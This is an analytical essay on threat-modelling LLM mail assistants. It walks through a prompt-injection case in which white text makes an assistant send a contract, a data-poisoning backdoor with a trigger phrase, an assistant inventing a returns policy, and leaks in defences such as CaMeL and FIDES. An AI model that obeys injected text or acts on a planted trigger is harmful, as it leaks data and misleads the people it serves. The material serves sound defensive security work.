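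Bishop Fox recommends using STRIDE and MAESTRO together, and reports that some organisations start by assuming their own agents are insider threats. Security teams normally use that term for employees, so an agent may be more like a person than like ordinary code.

### Comparing the model with a clerk

Like a learned model, a clerk who answers a company's mail is opaque. No analyst can predict the clerk's response to a message by examining the clerk's brain, and strangers do persuade clerks to break rules. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent with a customer service worker, who acts for an employer while outsiders try to mislead them. It concludes that designers should limit the damage from successful manipulation rather than rely on recognising every attempt. Companies already do this with people, for example by letting a clerk refund small sums but requiring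 a manager's approval for large ones.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams and social engineering misleading, because phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits the architecture of language models. The distinction is important for anyone trying to remove the weakness, but less so for threat modelling, because either way the team has to plan for a part of the system that outsiders can manipulate.

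Language models and people may differ in how easily an attacker can persuade them. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, uses the example of a customer who asks a drive-through worker for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker has instincts, experience of whom to trust, and procedures such as asking a manager. People also tend to stop when something feels wrong, and the essay argues that language models lack this reflex.

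The essay concedes that people fall for tricks too. A caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. Formal training may not help much. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks on phishing links.

The comparison is weakest on scale. A clerk reads one message at a time, and a colleague may notice something odd after the first few replies, whereas the assistant could answer hundreds of messages before anyone looks.

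Copies of a model with the same settings share the same weaknesses, unlike human clerks, who must each be fooled separately. nccdavid describes how attackers can download a publicly available model, recreate a target's settings and test many wordings without alerting the victim. Different models can also share a weakness. In Litvak's example, a phishing email about a vendor agreement got past nine of eleven models working under the same instructions.

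Finally, nobody can hold a model accountable, whereas a clerk may hesitate for fear of losing the job. If the assistant sends out the contract, the employee can truthfully deny having asked for it, and a log of outgoing mail will not show who caused the reply. To show that, the log would also need to include what the model had read. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests that operators may need to log the model's full input and output to spot suspicious activity. Such a log would also help trace who caused the reply.

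### Two assistants with the same diagram

The operator of a mail assistant can use the system prompt, the standing instructions that the program puts into every context, to tell the assistant to be careful. Litvak measured how much such instructions change an agent's security.

The study used 2,000 invented e-mails. Half were legitimate, and half were phishing mails built around real malicious links. Eleven models each decided whether to follow or block the link in every message under ten different prompts, giving 220,000 decisions. On average, the models let through 7% of the phishing mails under a prompt that put security first and 55% under one that cast the agent as assistant to a busy executive. For GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive OpenAI model, the figure went from under 1% to 97%.

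Part of this difference reflects general suspicion rather than skill at spotting phishing, since models given the security-first prompt also blocked 57% of legitimate mail on average, which would make most assistants useless. The prompts also differed in the question asked about each message, so Litvak tested the effect of the system prompt separately on two of Google's Gemini models. With a neutral question, a security-minded system prompt raised the share of phishing mail blocked from 52.8% to 98.5% for one model and from 45.1% to 97.8% for the other.

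The exact percentages are weak evidence about any particular product, because they come from one researcher's study of invented mail. The study omitted the sender checks that a real mail server performs, and it left out the more expensive reasoning models. It also did not test prompt injection, since the phishing mails were meant to deceive people and gave the models no instructions. It does provide evidence that two mail assistants with the same 18 elements and the same 61 candidate threats can differ greatly in risk because of a few sentences in their system prompts.

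A defender of STRIDE could reply that a mail server looks the same in the diagram whether or not it verifies signatures, and that teams have always had to judge the severity of each threat themselves. This partly answers the study. But a team can learn what the signature check does from the mail server's specification, whereas the effect of a system prompt is hard to predict from its wording.

The main instruction in one of Litvak's prompts was to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini blocked 93.7% of phishing emails, up from an average of 32.8% with six more general prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 94.6% to 75.4%. A team therefore has to test the prompt and the model together.

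### Treating the model as untrusted

One repair is to assume nothing about the model's behaviour. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix this in ordinary software, but David C argues that they cannot in language models. The possible damage is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. In the mail assistant, an outside sender might read the mailbox, change the memory or send mail in the employee's name.

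David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Outside senders have no right to send mail from the employee's account, so under this rule the assistant could not send mail from it while handling the supplier's message.

nccdavid, who also wants designers to treat models as potential attackers, describes a design that keeps more of the product working. It uses two models. One takes the employee's requests and has access to tools, but never sees text from outsiders. When the employee asks for a summary, this model puts a placeholder in its answer, and a second model without tools summarises the mail. Ordinary code then replaces the placeholder with the summary, after the model with the tools has finished. White text could still spoil the summary, but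 it could not send the contract. The price is that the model with the tools cannot draft a reply to a message it has never seen.

Treating the model as untrusted is safe as long as the team knows all the model's permissions. But the team can then conclude only that anything those permissions allow may happen. That conclusion would be the same for GPT-4o-mini under its safest prompt as under its riskiest, so it doesn't help a team that needs to give the model a risky permission choose a configuration.

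### Giving the model a contract

The other repair is to write down how the model should behave. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *RAD-AI*, add notation for learned components to two existing ways of documenting software. One addition is the non-determinism boundary, a line between the parts of a system that behave deterministically and those that do not. Designers attach a contract to each such boundary with three parts:

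- **Confidence specification:** how good the output must be, for instance that at least 92% of the items a model flags really belong in that class.
- **Fallback:** what the system does instead when the model fails, such as applying a fixed rule or asking a person.
- **Degradation profile:** how the quality of the output declines as conditions get worse.

For the mail assistant, this would be an annotation on flow 6, where the model's output enters the assistant program. Unlike the "untrusted" label, it would distinguish a well-configured assistant from a reckless one.

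Larsen and Moghaddam designed RAD-AI for conventional machine learning and leave language models to future work. They asked six practitioners how well it covers the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires, which is not a test of security. One of their examples is a model that plans public transport routes. Its operators retrain it if its average error exceeds 5.5 minutes for three days in a row. They can check this error because they find out how long each trip took, and because the traffic is not adversarial.

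An attacker can choose inputs on which a model does much worse than its measured error rates. With the prompt about matching domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 93.7% of phishing mails and only 3.8% of legitimate ones. A company could have written these numbers into a contract and confirmed them on Litvak's 2,000 messages. But in 73 of the phishing mails, the sender and the link had the same domain, which an attacker can arrange by registering one for about ten dollars a year. The model blocked only 30.1% of those, and an attacker who guessed the prompt would send only mail like this. The rate for legitimate mail also depended on which messages were tested. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate messages with links to other domains, the model blocked 72 of them.

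The fallback has a similar weakness, since it starts only when the system detects a problem. After a successful injection, the model may return a correctly formatted request to send a reply, just as it would if the employee had asked for one.

It is hard to see who could verify the confidence specification against an attacker. The model's developer can run many tests but does not know the company's system prompt or mail. The company knows both but can only try the attacks it thinks of. A reviewer can, however, verify a restriction enforced by ordinary code, such as a rule that no attachment is sent without the employee's approval, by reading the code, and the rule holds whatever the model produces.

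nccdavid recommends the same approach for a factory where a model decides when to stop production for safety. A separate check for conditions known to be dangerous should stop the machines even if the model does not.

### One type and a note

The first commitment, that each element has one type, holds if the team annotates the model. A team can draw the language model as a process, with its weights in a separate data store if the training data matters. But the type alone would let the team treat the model like the mail server, so the process also needs a note that anyone whose text reaches the model may influence its output, and a list of the actions that output can trigger. The team can write both from the design, and elements without a note keep their old threats, so the annotation preserves the structure of the method. The note should also name the model version and the system prompt,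 because a test of one combination may be weak evidence about another.

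## Trust boundaries when instructions and data arrive as one text

The second commitment is that trust changes only at lines between parts. A language model fits this poorly because everything it receives arrives in one context. In the mail assistant, the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and messages from strangers all travel along flow 5, a single arrow that crosses no trust boundary. The supplier's white text exploits this mixture. Tracing that text through the diagram shows where, if anywhere, an analyst using STRIDE would find the attack.

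### The supplier's message, flow by flow

The white text contains an instruction for the assistant to reply with the latest contract. Suppose the team examines each data flow in the attack and asks whether anyone is impersonating someone else or has altered the data.

| Flow | What it carries | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, outside sender to mail server | The supplier's message with the white text | The signature is valid and the text is what the supplier wrote |
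| 2, mail server to mailbox | The same message | The stored copy matches |
| 4, employee to assistant program | A request to summarise the morning's mail | The employee really did ask |
| 3, mailbox to assistant program | The morning's messages | The employee has the right to read them |
| 5, assistant program to language model | Standing instructions, request, notes and messages | The program assembled the context as its developers intended |
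| 6, language model to assistant program | A request to fetch the contract | The format is correct and the request comes from the model |
| 3, 5 and 6 again | The contract, then a request to send it in a reply | Same as before |
| 9, assistant program to mail server | The reply with the contract | The program uses the employee's account, as it should |
| 10, mail server to outside sender | The same reply | It goes to the address written on it |

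No flow shows spoofing or tampering. The employee gets an ordinary summary by flow 11 and notices nothing.

The attack ends in information disclosure, since the supplier now has the contract. But for a data flow, analysts usually check whether someone can read the data in transit. Encryption, the standard mitigation, would not prevent this disclosure, because the supplier is the recipient and could decrypt the contract.

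### Elevation of privilege without a clear location

The supplier can now send documents from the employee's account without permission, which fits Shostack's definition of elevation of privilege. It is less clear which element the threat belongs to. The mail server accepted a message from a properly logged-in program, and the assistant program carried out a correctly formatted request. The language model only produced text and has no account or permissions of its own.

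The model is the best of these three choices, because that is where the supplier's sentence gained the same authority as the employee's. The team could record the threat there, using the note on whose text reaches the model and which actions its output can trigger. However, this would not help the team much in deciding where to put a defence, because the change of trust happened between two sentences in the same flow, and the diagram has no location smaller than a flow.

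The team could split flow 5 into three arrows, for the standing instructions, the employee's request and the mail. They could then draw a trust boundary across the mail arrow, which carries the supplier's text. But all three arrows end at the same process and only flow 6 leaves it, so the team would still have to decide whether flow 6 carries the employee's authority or the supplier's.

Ordinary processes also take input from people with different rights. A mail server receives commands from strangers and from employees, and it has code, which a reviewer can read, that tracks who issued each command and what that person may do. The language model has no comparable code, so the team can name the threat but can't locate it in the diagram.

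### A boundary inside the context

One proposal is to draw the line where the change of trust happens. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, survey the security of language models that companies offer as cloud services, and define five trust boundaries. Four of them run between separate parties, such as the customer and the provider. The remaining one lies inside the context and separates three kinds of text, in decreasing order of privilege:

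- the developer's system prompt
- the user's input
- third-party content from documents, web pages and tools

The boundary between developer and user matters when an employee tries to override the company's instructions. The white text crosses the boundary between user and third-party content. Zhou and colleagues point out that this boundary, unlike the other four, has no enforcement point in current models, because developer, user and third-party text are all tokens in the same sequence.

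Microsoft draws a boundary slightly earlier, at the step where the assistant program assembles the prompt. At that point the program can still identify which text came from the mailbox. Once it joins the pieces, that information is lost unless the program passes it on.

Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks outside text to show the model where it came from. The program puts a random delimiter before and after the text, inserts a special character between all the words, or rewrites the text in an encoding the model can decode, such as base64. The system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence.

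Marked text therefore differs from a boundary that a program enforces, because its wording can affect whether the model respects the mark. A mail server that rejects messages with invalid signatures does so regardless of what they say. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) compares prompt instructions with a reference monitor, the component that checks every access in a secure system. Prompt instructions meet none of the traditional requirements for a reference monitor, which must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to verify completely.

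Shkolnikov's own design has both kinds of boundary. It gives each input a trust level, called a ring, based on the channel through which the input arrives. From most to least trusted, the channels are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the web. Ordinary code outside the model chooses the operation from the highest ring present. This code allows an outside action only if the inputs that control the action rank high enough. Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest of their rings.

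Because the number of rings is finite, Shkolnikov can prove case by case that no untrusted input can change the operation or authorise an action. The proof holds even if the supplier trained the model to help attackers, because the code never relies on the model's behaviour. The proof does rely on the operator, the assignment of channels, the checking code and the component that carries out actions.

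The defence for the content of answers has been tested but not proven. The model first rewrites each lower-ranked text as plain factual statements without commands, then answers from the rewritten versions, which the program has marked with their rings. With Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, these steps raised the share of injections that the system resisted from 27% to 94% and lowered answer quality by about 4%. The system resisted 87% of attacks adapted to the defence. These results come from one independent researcher's tests of one model and may not carry over to others, whereas the proof about actions doesn't depend on the model.

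The design can also give text from one person two different ranks. For example, a request the employee types might authorise a reply, while text the employee pastes in might not. This would help the mail assistant because employees paste strangers' messages into their requests.

### Signs in a camera image

Marks and rings both require a program that tracks where each piece of text came from. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies systems without such a program. In these systems, a model receives camera images along with a user's instructions and plans the actions of a vehicle or robot.

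In their example, a vehicle's camera picks up a sign that reads "TURN RIGHT". The sign may direct traffic around a roadblock, in which case the vehicle should obey it even if the user said to drive straight on. It may belong to a car park and be irrelevant to the journey, or an attacker may have put it up to send the vehicle off a cliff. In each case the same words reach the system as pixels in the camera image, so neither obeying every sign nor ignoring every sign is safe.

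Chang and colleagues tested seven models on image editing and household robot tasks. The models could read signs but often made little use of them in their plans. Those with better spatial perception tended to favour malicious signs over helpful ones. A defence that separates perception from decision-making kept over 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. The main evaluation was fairly small, with 250 image-editing cases and 100 robot cases. It measured how often the defence worked and did not rule out failures.

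In a data-flow diagram, the camera feed is one flow from one external entity, the surroundings. The team cannot split this flow by trust because the road authority and the attacker use the same channel. E-mail is easier to split because the assistant program receives each message separately and can record its source before passing it to the model.

### The least trusted input determines the label

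Information-flow control uses such records of where data came from. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s to track how data spreads through programs, and researchers now apply it to agents. In the approach Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes, each piece of data gets a label, and anything derived from labelled data inherits its labels. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

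This approach keeps the central idea of data-flow analysis while treating the model as a black box. The analyst assumes that any part of the context may have influenced any part of the output, and so doesn't have to predict which sentence the model will follow.

An integrity label says whether data may influence a protected action. In the simplest version, it is either "trusted" or "untrusted". If the context contains the items x₁ to xₙ, then

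label(output) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

where the symbol ⊔, called "join", gives the less trusted of two labels. One untrusted item is enough to make the whole output untrusted.

Suppose the employee has twelve new messages, eleven from colleagues and one from the supplier. The company trusts its standing instructions, the employee's request and its own staff, so only the supplier's message is labelled "untrusted". When the assistant program puts all twelve messages into the context, the output on flow 6 becomes untrusted. If company policy lets only trusted output trigger an email, the program refuses to send the contract, however the supplier worded the white text.

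The program also blocks everything else the assistant would send, including messages the employee asked for. A reply telling a colleague that Thursday is fine comes from the same context, so it gets the same label. The restriction can last beyond the morning. A note that the assistant saves to memory is untrusted, and loading it the next day makes that day's context untrusted even if no outsider has written.

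Labels can also protect confidentiality. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and only people on both lists may read anything derived from two sources. In Microsoft's example, an employee named Alex asks an agent to answer his mail. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Even with no attacker involved, the agent could reveal the figures in its reply to Marco. But once it has read both messages, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot send Marco a reply without approval.

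For the mail assistant, a confidentiality label on the contract would stop the reply to the supplier even without an integrity check, but the white text could still make the assistant send a rude or misleading message that contains no secrets. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) likewise observe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that a confidentiality policy limits the effect of an injection without preventing the injection itself.

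### Making the plan before reading the mail

The two-model design that nccdavid recommended, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, makes the assistant useful again. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines this design with labels and lets the planning model, which has the tools, pass stored text to a tool by name. Suppose the employee wants a summary of the morning's mail sent to a manager. The program stores the untrusted messages as MAIL-1 and the second model's summary of them as SUMMARY-1. The planning model then outputs a request for the program to send SUMMARY-1 to the manager, without having received either text.

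The policy can now require that the decision to send and the address be trusted, while allowing untrusted text in the message body.

Some requests depend on what the mail contains. If the employee wants a calendar entry for any meeting that someone proposes, the planning model needs information about whether the mail contains a proposal. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to "yes" or "no" and pass that answer to the planning model. The answer is still untrusted data, but a single bit is too small to carry an instruction. The second model extracts the date and participants separately, and the planning model never receives them.

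CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, fixes the plan earlier, before it calls any tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs this program and calls the tools. To extract values from untrusted text, it uses a second model that has no access to tools. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their records to a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that allows or denies the call.

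### What CaMeL and FIDES guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that the agent follows a plan derived from trusted information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this control-flow integrity, by analogy with a property of ordinary programs. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. The plan alone does not stop an attacker from changing the data that passes through it, such as the address to which a legitimate step sends a file. CaMeL relies on its policies to prevent this.

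FIDES guarantees that secret data does not flow directly to places where an attacker can read it, but an attacker who can watch the agent's actions may still infer secrets from them. If the agent books a train only when the mailbox contains a job offer, anyone who sees the booking learns about the offer. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because preventing such inferences would essentially mean forbidding every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

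Both systems trust the user's request, so if an employee pastes the supplier's message into a request, the white text reaches the planning model. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. *PACE* (2026) examines agents for which this assumption fails because attackers write some of the descriptions given to the planning model. A company that installs add-ons from strangers could be exposed to such attacks.

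Another assumption is that the software tracks labels without gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in CaMeL. In the first, a plan sets a variable to "rich", then changes it to "not rich" unless the customer's balance is high. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when it executes an assignment that depends on a secret. For a rich customer, that assignment never runs, so the variable stays public and the program may send it to anyone, even though it reveals that the balance is high. Researchers described this textbook flaw in the 1970s.

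The second leak comes from the loop that lets CaMeL retry after a failure. Each attempt reveals whether a policy blocked it, which may depend on a secret. Leaking one bit this way would do little harm, but the label tracking doesn't cover the loop, so an attacker could repeat the attack until they had the whole secret.

It is hard to say how serious the first leak is in practice, because it requires the plan to contain the right pattern and the attacker doesn't write the plan. Garby and colleagues also note that CaMeL has no general proof that its label tracking is sound, so there may be other gaps.

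### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the usual test for these defences, simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker's goals, and the testers plant injections in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without attacks, the agents completed these percentages of the tasks:

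| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The middle row shows what happens when one untrusted message makes the whole context untrusted. Averaged over the four settings, label checks cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it only to 50%. In travel, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with the same checks, because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o had trouble working with variable names instead of the text itself.

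A stronger model reduces this second problem. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Newer models probably handle stored names even better, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent without checks and none against either agent with checks. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This makes the result less impressive than it looks, because a company would have to assign its labels without knowing where the attacks will come from.

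In 2026, Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks on CaMeL with two newer models. With its policies switched on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each model, about half as many as without them. Garby and colleagues attribute the drop to restrictions so strict that many of the tasks become impossible. The policies blocked every attack in the completed runs.

Their analysis also shows that the plan, without labels, stops the attack in 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, because the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for that task. A plan to summarise recent payments, for example, has no step that sends money. The labels matter only in the other 47 combinations, where the attack could succeed within a legitimate plan.

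### Systems from 2026

Several newer systems try to recover the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose plans can explicitly declare an untrusted value trusted, a step they call endorsement. The planning model makes each endorsement before receiving any untrusted text, and a reviewer can see it in the plan. Endorsement affects only a value's integrity label, so confidentiality labels still protect secrets. Randori completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

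Unlike CaMeL, Randori also has machine-checked proofs that its interpreter rules out leaks such as the one through the branch that does not run. The proofs assume that whoever writes the tool library labels the sources correctly and checks the labels before sensitive actions. They also do not prevent the planning model from endorsing too much.

The agent in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the two-model design in another way. A subordinate model that has read untrusted text can keep calling tools, as long as the labels permit each call. Garby and colleagues report that strict policies still reduced the agent's successes on the 21 Slack tasks from 15 to 8, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same policies.

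Nikolaou and colleagues keep CaMeL's policies and add a check before the plan runs. Their example is a security team's agent that must not disconnect a computer from the network without approval. The software translates the plan into a diagram of states and transitions, then searches every possible path for one that reaches the disconnection without approval. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model, which repairs the plan. The check may reject some safe plans because it allows for loops running any number of times. A similar rule could require the mail assistant to get the employee's approval before sending any attachment.

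Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also added experimental labels to the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, though they don't yet cover all tools. The labels mark files and issues from public code repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This rule is simple to apply, but a stranger's text becomes trusted if an employee copies it into a private repository.

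### False values in the correct format

Labels limit what untrusted text can influence, but they don't show whether the text is true. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to tell the warehouse when the supplier's delivery will arrive. The visible text of the message gives 4 June, and the white text adds that the date is now 14 June. The model without tools returns 14 June, which is a valid date. The plan is the one the employee wanted, the warehouse is the right recipient, and the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message, so the assistant sends the warehouse the wrong date.

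Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an injected instruction makes the second model produce an empty summary. They suggest a stricter policy that requires the content to be trusted too. That policy would stop the false date from reaching the warehouse, but it would also block the true date.

The supplier could also have lied in the visible text, and a human clerk would have passed the lie on. In that respect, the company with labels is no worse off than it was before it had an assistant. But white text makes the deception harder to discover, because an employee who checks the original message sees the correct date.

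Limiting an answer to "yes" or "no" doesn't solve this problem either. It restricts what an attacker can say, but one wrong answer may still do serious harm. If the employee tells the assistant to accept the supplier's offer if the price is the same as last year, the supplier only needs to get the second model to answer "yes", even if the price has gone up.

### Instructions that really are in the mail

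Some requests cannot be planned in advance, because the employee wants the assistant to follow instructions in a message. The right actions depend on data that the agent has yet to read in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, 43% of its Slack tasks and 5% of its workspace tasks. In several banking tasks, the agent is asked to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these tasks, as Costa and colleagues intended, because the file is untrusted.

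When a task requires following instructions in a file, Randori can complete it by endorsing the file, but both of its failures came from one such task. The user asks the agent to pay a bill as a text file instructs, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues report that the same case was one of only two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation, and that CaMeL's developers consider it outside their threat model. They regard it as a limit of information-flow control in general, because only someone who understands the file could find the payment suspicious.

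In a run without policies, CaMeL also undermined its own separation. Told to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that could turn each instruction into a call to the matching tool. The plan came entirely from the trusted request, as CaMeL requires, but it let whoever wrote the file choose the actions.

This problem arises for the mail assistant if the employee says "do whatever the supplier needs". That gives the supplier some authority, so the white text is no longer obviously an injection. The employee presumably meant things like confirming a delivery date, not sending the contract. An integrity label can't express this difference, because it records who wrote the text but not what that person may ask for. A confidentiality label would still prevent the assistant from sending the contract, because the supplier is not one of the contract's permitted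 readers.

Otherwise, the program can ask the employee before it acts. Microsoft wants the program to ask only when labels aren't enough to decide whether a call is allowed, because the company finds that constant approval requests scale poorly and make people less vigilant.

### Adding labels to the diagram

The label rule also determines whose authority flow 6 carries, a question that came up when the team split flow 5. The team can label each flow from outside and pass the labels along the arrows. If an ordinary process keeps its inputs apart, its outgoing flows may have different labels, and a reviewer can confirm the separation in the code. Every flow out of a language model takes the least trusted label among the model's inputs. The team then records a threat wherever an untrusted flow can trigger a protected action.

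Applying this procedure to the original mail assistant reveals the supplier's attack even if the analyst hasn't thought of white text. Flow 1 is untrusted, and so are flows 2, 3 and 5 when they carry the supplier's message. Flow 6 gets the same label, and it can trigger flow 9, which sends mail in the employee's name. The procedure passes the test for keeping the method's structure because it is finite, starts from the diagram and adds no threats to a system without learned components.

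The two-model design also adds one process and two flows to the diagram, raising the number of candidate threats from 61 to 73. If the team draws a trust boundary around the second model, the number of threats at elements touching a boundary rises from 28 to 40. Each model's context now has one level of trust, and ordinary code controls what passes between the models. Trust again changes only at boundaries between parts, as the second commitment requires.

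A company that buys a finished assistant usually cannot redesign it this way. Its diagram still has a single model that mixes trusted and untrusted text, and the commitment fails at that element. The team can still use the labels to identify which actions a stranger could trigger, then switch off the riskiest ones or require approval for them.

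## Whether a fixed list of threat categories can still be used

The third commitment is that threats come from a list that exists before anyone draws the system. The team found the supplier's attack by following labels through the diagram, and needed no new category because they could record it as elevation of privilege. But an injected instruction is only one of the things that can go wrong with a language model. Since 2021, several groups have changed STRIDE's list for learned components, and they differ in what they change.

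### Four cases for the mail assistant

Four cases help to compare the methods. Only the first two involve an attacker.

- **Injected instruction.** The supplier's white text makes the assistant send out the contract.
- **Poisoned training data.** The company trains the model further on employees' old mail. Someone who can write to that folder adds examples that teach the model to send any document requested in a message containing a certain phrase.
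- **Invented fact.** A customer asks how long he has to return goods. Nothing in the mailbox or the memory contains the answer, and the assistant replies that he has 60 days. The company's limit is 14.
- **Literal request.** The employee tells the assistant to send the new price list to everyone who asked for it. A competitor had also asked, openly and under its own name, so the assistant sends it the list.

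Three of these fit STRIDE categories. The white text is elevation of privilege, and poisoning is tampering if the team draws the old mail as a data store. The price list is information disclosure, because the competitor had no permission to see it. None of the six categories fits the invented returns policy. Nobody impersonated anyone or altered any data, the service was running, and the assistant was allowed to reply to customers.

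### Asking how training data can fail

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) keeps STRIDE's six threats but redefines the security properties they violate. It is unrelated to a 2026 paper of the same name.

| Property | Threat if it is lost | Meaning for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Spoofing | One can verify that an output came from this model |
| Integrity | Tampering | Outsiders cannot change or add to the information that the model uses or produces during its life cycle |
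| Non-repudiation | Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced its output |
| Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Using the model reveals only its input and output |
| Availability | Denial of service | The model's outputs are useful and clearly different from noise |
| Authorisation | Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs |

Mauri and Damiani give a precise definition of confidentiality for classifiers. Let F be a model trained on a set of labelled examples, and let F′ be a model trained on the same set with one example, e, replaced by a random one. F is confidential if someone who watches it run can infer no more about e than someone who watches F′ run. A model that classifies each new item by finding the most similar training example fails this test badly, because the training set is part of the model.

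To find threats, the analyst goes through the assets at each stage of the model's life, from the first requirements to maintenance, and considers how each could fail. Mauri and Damiani list such failure modes for seven kinds of data and link each kind to properties and threats. They demonstrate the method on a renewable energy company whose model predicts equipment failures at power stations. One asset is the stream of training data that the company sends to an outside platform, and the analysis of that stream runs as follows:

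1. The stream consists of labelled data, meaning sensor readings marked with the right answer.
2. Labelled data fails if enough items go missing, enough false items get in or enough labels change. Any of these can shift the line the model draws between classes.
3. To prevent such failures, the stream needs integrity and authenticity, so the threats are tampering and spoofing.
4. A threat tree for tampering has two main branches. An attacker can inject readings that did not come from the company, or change the labels on genuine ones.
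5. Cards at the power stations sign every reading, so the analyst deletes the first branch. But the company adds the labels later, and the signatures do not cover them. Changing labels remains possible.

This useful result comes from the design. An analyst who knew only that the data was signed might have considered it safe.

However, identifying the threats to an asset takes more judgement than is apparent from the tables. The general table lists authenticity, confidentiality, availability and authorisation as the properties that raw data needs. In the energy example, the properties listed for the stream of raw data are authenticity and integrity, because the expert chooses the properties of interest for each asset. Another expert could choose differently, and Mauri and Damiani tried the method on only this one system.

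STRIDE-AI handles poisoned training data best, since the attacker's planted examples are false items that get into the labelled data. The other three cases are harder. Under the new definition of authorisation, the supplier and every other outside sender commit a violation by writing to the company, because their messages become input to the model. The definition therefore does not distinguish an injection from an ordinary message. It suits a model with a known set of users, but a mail assistant has to accept text from strangers.

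The new definition of confidentiality even excludes a case that STRIDE had covered. The price list reached the competitor through the model's output, which the new definition allows the model to reveal. A team therefore has to keep the old meaning of information disclosure alongside the new one. The invented returns policy does not clearly count as a loss of availability either. It is not useful, but the listed failure mode for a model's results is that they convey little information, and "60 days" is specific, confidently stated and wrong.

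### Looking assets up in catalogues

In Mauri and Damiani's method, the analyst matches assets with threats by hand. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates this step. The user names a key asset and the property that matters most for it, then draws the system with a library of 72 symbols for AI assets. The software extracts the assets from the drawing and looks them up in catalogues from ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), OWASP (a non-profit organisation for software security) and MITRE (an American research organisation). The user decides which of the suggested threats apply and gets a list of countermeasures. In an optional last step, the software turns the user's estimates of frequency and cost into a range of likely financial losses.

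This approach still derives threats from the diagram, but the list of possible threats is no longer short, and it changes whenever the catalogues do.

Von der Assen and colleagues asked seven people without security training to analyse a healthcare platform in which four experts had already found 44 threats. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, found all the relevant threats. This result is encouraging for a method meant for non-specialists, but the tool's collection of 96 threats already included all 44, so the participants only had to recognise them. The trial therefore doesn't show whether they could find threats missing from the collection.

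A second trial, at a law firm, shows how the choice of key asset affects which threats the analysis looks for. The firm was considering using a language model to draft objection letters from customer records and case files supplied by a third party. It named customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the key property. Errors in the letters seemed less critical because an adviser would check each one. The analysis identified three main threats: customer data leaking through the text given to the model, sensitive data in the model's output, and theft from the customer database.

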